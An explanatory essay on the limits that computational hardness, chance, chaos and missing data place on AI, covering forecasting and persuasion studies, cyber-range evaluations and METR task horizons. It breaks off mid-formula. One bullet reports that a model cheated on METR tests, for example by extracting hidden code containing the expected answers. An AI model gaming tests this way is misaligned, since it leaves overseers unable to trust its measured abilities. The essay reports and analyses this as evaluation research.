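Some tasks become so much harder as they grow that extra computing power seems to make little difference. Suppose the computation needed for an exact solution doubles with each item added to a problem, and a computer can just manage 50 items. With a thousand times more power it could manage about 60, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and with a million times more it could manage about 70. If the computation grew only as the square of the number of items, a thousand times more power would raise the limit from 50 items to about 1,580.

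The best known exact methods for many practical problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Most experts believe that no exact method can avoid this, though nobody has proved it.

Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes some writers' conclusion that even a brilliant AI would achieve little more than people do. Their argument is that most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so the best system will solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, earn only slightly larger rewards, and make little difference in the long run. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has argued similarly that mathematicians will never run out of work. Branwen objects that chess and Go are also computationally hard, yet machines already play them far better than people. The objection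 works against Myhrvold, but it needs a qualification, because complexity theory describes how the required computation grows with the size of the board, and real Go boards stay the same size.

Branwen's most useful reply is that people seldom need the exact answer. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length, or less than 5 extra kilometres in every 10,000. Practical problems are also often easier than the worst case, and researchers have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities.

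This reply weakens the claim that hardness stops machines, but it also implies a limit on how far a better machine can pull ahead. If today's software is already within 0.05 per cent of the best route, no future system can shorten the trip by more than that. So in route planning, the small room left for improvement limits the gains more than hardness does.

His second reply is that a clever system can change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way by sight, but the owner can stick barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself. Engineers can give a self-driving car laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Changing the problem can remove a barrier that no amount of computing power would have overcome, but someone must be able to alter the surroundings.

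Branwen also argues that a small edge can decide a contest. He takes Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 and a 2016 engine, Komodo, rated 3,358. The Elo formula gives Komodo 94 per cent of the points. If it won 94 per cent of individual games and lost the rest, it would win a five-game match with this probability:

0.94⁵ + 5 × 0.94⁴ × 0.06 + 10 × 0.94³ × 0.06² = 0.998

The three terms are the chances of winning five, four and three games. Carlsen's chance falls from 1 in 17 in a single game to 1 in 500 in the match. In reality he would probably get most of his points from draws, which would make winning the match even less likely. Slightly better choices at every move also add up over the 50 moves of a game.

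A 476-point lead is large, but the principle also holds for smaller leads if the contest is long enough. It applies only when the leader takes most of the reward and there is room for one side to do better. It would not help a perfect noughts and crosses player, who has no room to improve, or a delivery firm with no rivals.

### Success on a single task

The Elo formula also works when the opponent is a task instead of a player. In a common model, a system's chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is an S shape, when plotted against the logarithm of its computing power:

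chance of success = 1/(1 + (C₅₀/C)^a)

C is the system's computing power, usually including the effect of better algorithms, which let the same hardware do more. C₅₀ is the computing power at which the system succeeds half the time, and the parameter a sets how steep the curve is. Psychologists use the same kind of curve for exam questions, with a person's ability in place of the logarithm of computing power.

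Password guessing shows why the logarithm is a natural choice. If a program makes independent guesses and checks each one, it needs about 22 times as many guesses to have a 90 per cent chance of success as to have a 10 per cent chance, whether the password is short or long. When the chance of success is plotted against the logarithm of the number of guesses, the curve is similar in shape to a logistic curve, though not exactly logistic, and a longer password moves it to the right without stretching it.

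If raising the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent takes ten times the computing power, a is about 1.9. A system with a tenth of C₅₀ then succeeds 1.2 per cent of the time, and one with ten times C₅₀ succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time. With a hundred times C₅₀, the failure rate is about 1 in 6,600. Giving the system a further million times more computing power barely improves its performance on this task.

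But more computing power does open up harder tasks. In the model, each tenfold increase raises the difficulty a system can handle by the same amount. Gains on any one task are bounded, but a system can keep moving to harder tasks indefinitely if its computing power grows tenfold at each step. The earlier calculation about hard problems is a special case in which each added item doubles C₅₀, so a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 3.3 items and a millionfold increase adds about 20.

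This model makes the IQ of 10,000 that Chollet mocked look unlikely for a reason that does not depend on his optimum. If ten times the computing power is worth 50 IQ points, going from 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, and reaching 10,000 would take 198. The 50-point figure is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and IQ tests have no meaning at such levels anyway. The Sun's entire power output is just under 18 tenfold increases above the consumption of a one-gigawatt data centre, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Better chips and algorithms would reduce the power required, but hardly by enough to make 10,000 plausible.

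Slow growth in this sense can still leave a wide gap between two systems. If the first has a hundred times the computing power of the second, there are tasks on which the first succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time and the second 1.2 per cent. The gap depends only on the ratio of their computing power, so it is as wide at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

The model puts every task on a single scale of difficulty, although, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, AI systems are unexpectedly good at some tasks and bad at others. Its good fit to past results may come partly from how researchers choose benchmark problems. They pick ones that current systems sometimes fail and later systems will probably solve, so almost any kind of progress would trace an S-shaped curve. The formula also assumes that enough computing power eventually brings success, which is false when the answer depends on chance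 or on data that nobody has.

### The best program a computer could run

A system can also improve without more computing power by running a better program on the same machine. *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?* transcribes part of an interview with Patel in which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed how far this could go. He begins with a computer that performs a fixed number of operations, such as 10⁴⁰. It can run only finitely many programs, so for any goal and any way of scoring results, at least one of them must be the best.

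Christiano thinks that even with unlimited computing power, there would be a best possible way to act for any given goal. Finding it would almost certainly involve something like simulating every universe the system might be in, which he guesses would take doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 10, that could mean 2 to the power of 2¹⁰ steps, a number with 309 digits. Nothing in the physical universe could find this best way to act, so the limit that matters for a real machine is the best program for its hardware.

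Nobody knows a practical way to find that program. In principle someone could run every candidate to the end and score it, because the number of operations is fixed. But there are about 10³⁰ programs only 100 bits long, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. A short program can also be surprisingly good. AlphaZero's learning method, for example, takes far less space to write down than the skill it produces.

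Nobody knows how far present systems are below the best possible, either. Later improvements give only a minimum for how far earlier systems fell short. Stockfish 14 was the strongest engine of its day, and three years later version 17 matched its play on the same hardware in a sixth of the time or less. Version 14 therefore used at least six times as much computation as its results required, and nothing about it at the time would have shown this. The same could be true of Stockfish 19, or it could already be close to the best program that an ordinary computer can run.

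## Limits set by chance, chaos and missing data

A chess position contains everything a player needs to find the best move, so a faster computer or a better program can keep getting closer to perfect play. For many other questions people ask, the available facts don't determine the answer. Even the best program a computer could run would sometimes be wrong about who will win an election next year.

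### What a perfect forecaster would score

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and researchers often grade them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

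Suppose the true chance is 70 per cent. Over many such events, a forecaster who gives the probability p will score on average:

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who knows the exact odds still averages a Brier score of 0.21 (the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better). That error is irreducible, and anything above it depends on the forecaster. Someone who says 60 per cent averages 0.22, so perfect knowledge of the odds would improve their score by only 0.01. Someone who always says 50 per cent averages 0.25.

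Luck easily hides a difference of 0.01. In this example, a tester would need about 340 independent questions for the perfect forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. The lead could still be worth money. On a prediction market, a buyer who knows that an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a profit of 10 cents, or 17 per cent, on a contract that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the event happens.

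The size of the irreducible error depends on what information the forecaster has, so better data can reduce it but better judgement alone can't. Suppose a new poll splits those events into two equal groups, one with a 90 per cent chance and the other with a 50 per cent chance. The best possible average score falls from 0.21 to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. That improvement of 0.04 is four times as large as the gain from moving a 60 per cent forecast to the exact odds.

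### Why weather forecasts run out

Some systems are hard to predict even though they follow fixed rules. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, and a simple formula gives the time before they ruin a forecast:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

A forecast stays useful for a time T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), where δ is the error in the initial measurements, Δ is the largest error the user can accept, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of half a degree and becomes useless at four degrees. The error can double three times before then, which takes six days. Measurements a thousand times better would make the forecast last about 20 days longer, and another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days.

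This curve is logarithmic, so it has no ceiling, but forecasts of the real atmosphere may have one. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, argued that small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones. A mistake about a single cloud doubles much sooner than a mistake about a storm system. If halving the initial error adds two days to the forecast, halving it again adds one, the next halving adds half a day, and so on, the total gain never exceeds four days, however good the measurements become. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives a common estimate that weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead.

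Machine-learning weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. DeepMind's GenCast (2024) beat the leading physics-based system, run by the European weather centre, on 97 per cent of the measures its developers checked, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The physics-based system had evidently not been making full use of its data. But the comparison stopped at 15 days, so it can't show whether the limit on forecasting lies further out.

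In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim, at the University of Washington, tested the limit with GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model. They adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 to bring the forecasts closer to the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. Nobody could do this in real time, because the adjustment requires knowing the later weather. The adjustment also partly compensates for GraphCast's own faults, since the same adjusted conditions reduced the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 per cent.

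In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that very small errors in the machine-learning model Pangu-Weather do not grow as fast as theory and physics-based models predict. A model that lacks this rapid error growth, which Lorenz described, will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Machine learning has improved forecasts within the usual two-week horizon, but there is no good evidence that it has extended it.

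Chaos also leaves averages predictable. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July next year, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January.

### What records cannot show about causes

Even with perfect records and no chaos, a forecaster may be unable to tell what would happen if someone acted differently. Suppose 500 people out of 1,000 take a vitamin supplement, and 80 per cent of them stay healthy, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The supplement may work, or it may do nothing and 600 of the 1,000 may be careful people who stay healthy anyway, 400 of whom take it. Both explanations fit the same records, but they would lead to different results in a trial that gave the supplement to people at random.

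| | The supplement works | Careful people take it |
|---|---|---|
| Records: takers who stay healthy | 80% | 80% |
| Records: others who stay healthy | 40% | 40% |
| Trial: people given it who stay healthy | 80% | 60% |
| Trial: people not given it who stay healthy | 40% | 60% |

Neither more records of the same kind nor more intelligence would help, because these records don't contain the information needed to identify the cause. Records do sometimes reveal causes. If these had included how careful each person was, a researcher could have compared equally careful people. Patterns among three or more variables can rule out some explanations, and a lottery or an administrative accident sometimes acts as an unplanned trial. A more capable AI system would probably notice more of these opportunities. Where there are none, someone has to run an experiment, which takes time.

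Governments and companies mostly want forecasts of what their choices will cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash is if that party wins. A correct answer to a conditional question may not reveal a cause. If a party tends to win when a recession is already on its way, a good forecaster will expect more crashes after its victories, even if the victories do not cause them.

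About a year before that November 2026 post, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs a leading test of AI forecasters, found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts quoted in the post expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse forecasters than the best people.

### Two views of where people stand

These limits apply to everyone, but they don't show how close people already are to them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trained people are very close in at least two areas. They expect AI to far surpass people, as it has in chess, in relatively few real-world mental tasks, because human slowness seldom matters much outside such games. In many other tasks, they say, irreducible error is high and "human performance is essentially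 near that limit".

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the predictions need sharpening, since it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience or poorly calibrated probabilities.

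Kaj Sotala, then a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, had argued in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* against writers who thought that an unpredictable world makes intelligence beyond a certain point nearly useless. He agreed that prediction has limits and that noise builds up over time, in societies as well as in weather, but he pointed out that people aren't necessarily near those limits. In a 2016 draft of the paper, he also doubted that the limits of prediction would restrict AI much. He dropped that claim in the later version and concluded only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

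The best evidence here comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, so the analysts can't have been near the limit of what their data allowed. On the 0-to-1 scale used above, the superforecasters scored about 0.125 in the first year and the other participants about 0.185. That gap is six times the one between the 60 per cent forecaster and the perfect one. The first-year figure overstates the superforecasters' skill, since the organisers picked them for their good scores, but they scored about 0.035 by the end of the second year, on different questions.

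People have put the limit of prediction in the wrong place before. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts predicted long-term political events no better than newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. The superforecasters' questions were mostly about events less than a year away, so their success is compatible with that conclusion, but anyone who had extended it to short-term questions would have been badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim than Kahneman and Klein, because they put the limit just above the best teams rather than just above ordinary experts.

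### AI against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made a disputed claim of parity in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench combines dataset questions, generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, with market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. FRI could not distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

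FRI adds that its results are more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than with outperforming them. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation. This extrapolation becomes less reliable each month.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment criticises the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. It mainly objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although a large randomised trial had shown that teams do better. It also thinks AI systems may be copying the market prices they see. FRI had found that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

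The company's own example is less convincing. Before the US central bank's decision in September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, so the superforecasters scored better. But if the true chance was 92 per cent, their forecast was overconfident and would still have scored better 92 per cent of the time. One correct result can't show whether their certainty was justified.

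The copying charge has some independent support. In the pseudonymous analysis *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly beat it after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median came closest. These results would be expected if market prices are near the lowest error achievable with public information, but also if every forecaster relied on the price too heavily to improve on it.

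Live tournaments do not rely on the 2024 baseline. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time. Hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of oil and whether a virus outbreak would spread beyond one ship. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them.

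The Hindustan Times notes that the cup looks only four months ahead and that its entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches.

Metaculus's FutureEval series provides a better controlled comparison, in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score in each season. A score of zero would mean the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals won.

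| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer of 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals still did better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot, but they held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

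So far, then, the forecasting prediction has survived. The bots caught up with trained people very quickly and have not clearly passed them. (The *AI forecasting in 2026* review discounts papers that claimed parity earlier by testing bots on questions that had already been settled, because information about the outcome can leak into such tests.)

The reason behind the prediction has less support. Equal scores might mean that people and bots are both close to the limit of what can be predicted, or that the bots learned from the same news reports and human reasoning that people use and have only just caught up. Telling the Future finds flaws in the bots that should be easy to fix, such as failing to read some web pages, and infers that they are not near their limit. The bots also do research in half an hour that would take a person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.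 Narayanan and Kapoor say that human slowness seldom matters, but in forecasting, speed lets a system consult more evidence.

Testing mixed teams of people and bots would help to decide between these explanations. Suppose again that an event has a true chance of 70 per cent, and a person forecasts 60 per cent while a bot forecasts 80. Each forecast has an average score of 0.22, but combining them gives 70 per cent, which has an average score of 0.21. If mixed teams reliably beat both the professionals and the bots with the same information, neither side can be at the floor. Some AI systems could also lower the floor, because their developers buy data that most forecasters never see. The start-up Mantic, for example, feeds its system paywalled data. A win due to such data would show the value of the data, not that people had been reasoning badly.

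### AI against expert persuaders

In persuasion, irreducible error would be the part of a person's response that no choice of words can affect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people, testing whether experts are already near that limit. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

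The researchers gave the human experts a lot of help. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The best performers won up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for the second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

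| Persuader | Average shift, in points, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the first two experiments, none of the 318 individual estimates for human persuaders was higher than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

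In the fourth experiment, each person had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more and faster. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The number of checkable factual claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. The researchers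 had also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared text.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says that evidence has refuted their predictions about both forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. That is premature for forecasting. The persuasion experiments do contradict the general claim that experts are near the limit, at least for changing opinions in text conversations with strangers. Experts with strong incentives and hours of coaching moved opinions about three-quarters as far as the AI did. The limit itself may not have changed, but it was clearly further above the experts than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed. Their remark that speed is irrelevant in most areas also looks wrong here. They could reply that a debater who pastes in AI-written arguments would do as well as the AI. That is probably true, but if "trained people"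 includes people who pass on a machine's words, almost no result could count against the claim.

Their specific prediction, about acting against one's own interest, is still untested. Changing a survey answer requires no sacrifice. In their essay, they had already dismissed an earlier test in which participants gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus.

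The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. But people may talk to AI systems every day, and nobody has yet measured whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

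## How gains in degree can become new kinds of ability

The AI persuaders beat champion debaters mainly by writing more and faster, which is a difference of degree. On long tasks, even a small difference of degree can determine whether a system ever finishes.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, one failed step ruins the whole task, and the chance of success at each step is the same whatever came before. Then:

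chance of finishing = pⁿ

Here p is the reliability per step and n is the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

When a system's success rate on single steps rises from 90 to 99 per cent, its success rate on a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row rises from about one in 38,000 attempts to more than one in three. Someone testing only single steps would see a useful but unremarkable gain.

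A system finishes a task half the time when the number of steps is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. That is roughly 7 steps at 90 per cent reliability, 69 at 99 per cent and 690 at 99.9 per cent. Gains in reliability at each step are bounded, since it can't exceed 100 per cent, but the length of task they make possible has no such limit.

A system can get the same result without making fewer mistakes if it notices them and tries again. If each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing a step is 99 per cent with two attempts and 99.9 per cent with three. Allowing three attempts per step would therefore raise the chance of finishing 100 steps from 0.003 per cent to 90 per cent, with only about 111 attempts on average instead of 100. But the system must be able to see that a step has failed and still be able to try again. It can rerun a computer program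 that crashes, but it cannot take back an email sent to the wrong person.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a task with a known number of steps. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that they would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

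If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need 96.3 per cent reliability per step to finish 30 per cent of its runs and 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent. On that assumption, a gain of about two percentage points per step doubled the finishing rate. Some of the difference may also be due to luck. If the two versions were equally good and had the same nine successes in total, the later one would still do at least this much better about 18 per cent of the time.

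AISI's averages don't fit the assumption of equal reliability at every step very well. A model with 96.3 per cent reliability that stopped at its first failure would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview completed 22. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies 95.3 per cent reliability, which should have let it finish about one run in five and given it only about a 9 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Both mismatches are small for so few runs, but they would be expected if models got through long easy stretches and then got stuck at the same few hard steps. In the extreme case, a model could always complete 31 steps and have improved from 30 to 60 per cent on the remaining one.

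There are other reasons to doubt that the steps are independent. A model that learns something useful early in a run can find later steps easier, and it can retry some steps but not others. AISI also stops a run after 100 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), so a slow run can fail without any decisive mistake. AISI found that the models still benefited from a larger allowance. The number of steps is also partly a choice. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. If these were nine independent stages, the same improvement in finishing would require the success rate per stage to rise from 87.5 to 94.5 per cent, which sounds much larger than the rise needed per step.

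In December 2026 AISI reported on a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no route planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer models solved the simulation in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

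AISI noticed a change in how the models worked as well as in how often they succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, behavior that no earlier simulation had brought out. The test was easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A pass-or-fail result also can't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came.

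### How long a task a model can finish

Most work doesn't come with a known number of steps, so METR's time horizons measure a task's length by the time people need to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes timing skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and having the model try each one, usually six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This length indicates how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

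*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That rate is roughly a tenfold increase each year, which would correspond to moving down one row of the table every year if steps were independent.

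In METR's data, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success on every such task, six attempts would give a mixed result 97 per cent of the time. So the model could do some tasks and not others of similar length, and trying again would have helped with only about a third of them.

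OpenAI's records of its own research work support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Under the simple model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so agents would have completed only 21 per cent of the longer tasks. The kind of work made a bigger difference than the length did. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

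A curve this shallow also means that high reliability comes only on very short tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times too long for work at these companies. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and the size of that adjustment is uncertain. METR had warned that its tasks are tidier than real jobs and that the people it timed knew less about each task than someone who does that work every day.

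The measurement has other weak points.

- METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable for its older set of tasks, which had too few long ones. AISI's similar set for cybersecurity has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.
- Models sometimes cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended heavily on how it counted attempts in which the model had exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.
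- The tasks are checkable, which is also where reinforcement learning works best. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that added longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays that METR's staff judged none of the new tests that AI models designed to be useful, and that the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

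Longer horizons are therefore good evidence that improving reliability makes new tasks possible, but mainly tasks with a clear definition of success.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of GPT-3 all scored close to zero, but scores jumped at 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

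A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is correct, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 77 per cent. The model improved steadily, but the all-or-nothing score made the improvement look sudden. The same arithmetic applies to long tasks.

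When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the jump in its scores became a smooth rise. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two harsh scoring rules. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing similarly harsh scoring rules.

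Later work partly supported both positions. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) predicted several supposedly emergent results from the scores of weaker models. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, even with smooth scoring, models did no better than guessing until their general error at predicting text fell below a threshold. So the scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

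Schaeffer's argument is about forecasting. When a sudden jump in one measure reflects smooth improvement in another, someone who tracks the smooth one can predict the jump. The jump can still matter, because a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person.

### From chimpanzees to cities

Human evolution is the best-known example of a gain in degree that became a gain in kind. Humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same cell types and layout. Yet humans have language, science and cities, and chimpanzees have none of them. Yudkowsky and others argue from this, roughly, that a moderate change in a brain can open up abilities that no amount of effort could have given its predecessor, and that a moderate change in an AI system might do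 the same.

Brain size alone can't be the cause, since elephants have larger brains than people. The argument also depends on some small change in wiring or in the way people learn, and nobody knows exactly what it was. Crossing one threshold doesn't show that there is another above it.

AI development offers a rough comparison. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 70 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3, which is nearly four successive triplings. GPT-4 was much better, but the difference was not like that between a chimpanzee and a person. This weakens the idea that any tripling is enough to produce a new kind of ability. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because both models might have been on the same side of whatever threshold matters, and training computation isn't a close equivalent of brain size.

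The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a different explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people became powerful because they learn from one another so well that knowledge accumulates over generations until it exceeds what anyone could have worked out alone. Despite their modern human brains, European explorers repeatedly starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because they didn't know which plants to eat or how to prepare them.

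Henrich illustrates the point with two imaginary groups. Each of the Geniuses has a one-in-ten chance of inventing a certain tool in a lifetime but only one friend to learn from. Each of the Butterflies has a one-in-a-thousand chance but ten friends. Anyone who hasn't invented the tool has a 50 per cent chance of picking it up from each friend who has it. The long-run share of people with the tool, q, then satisfies:

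q = a + (1 − a)(1 − (1 − q/2)ᶠ)

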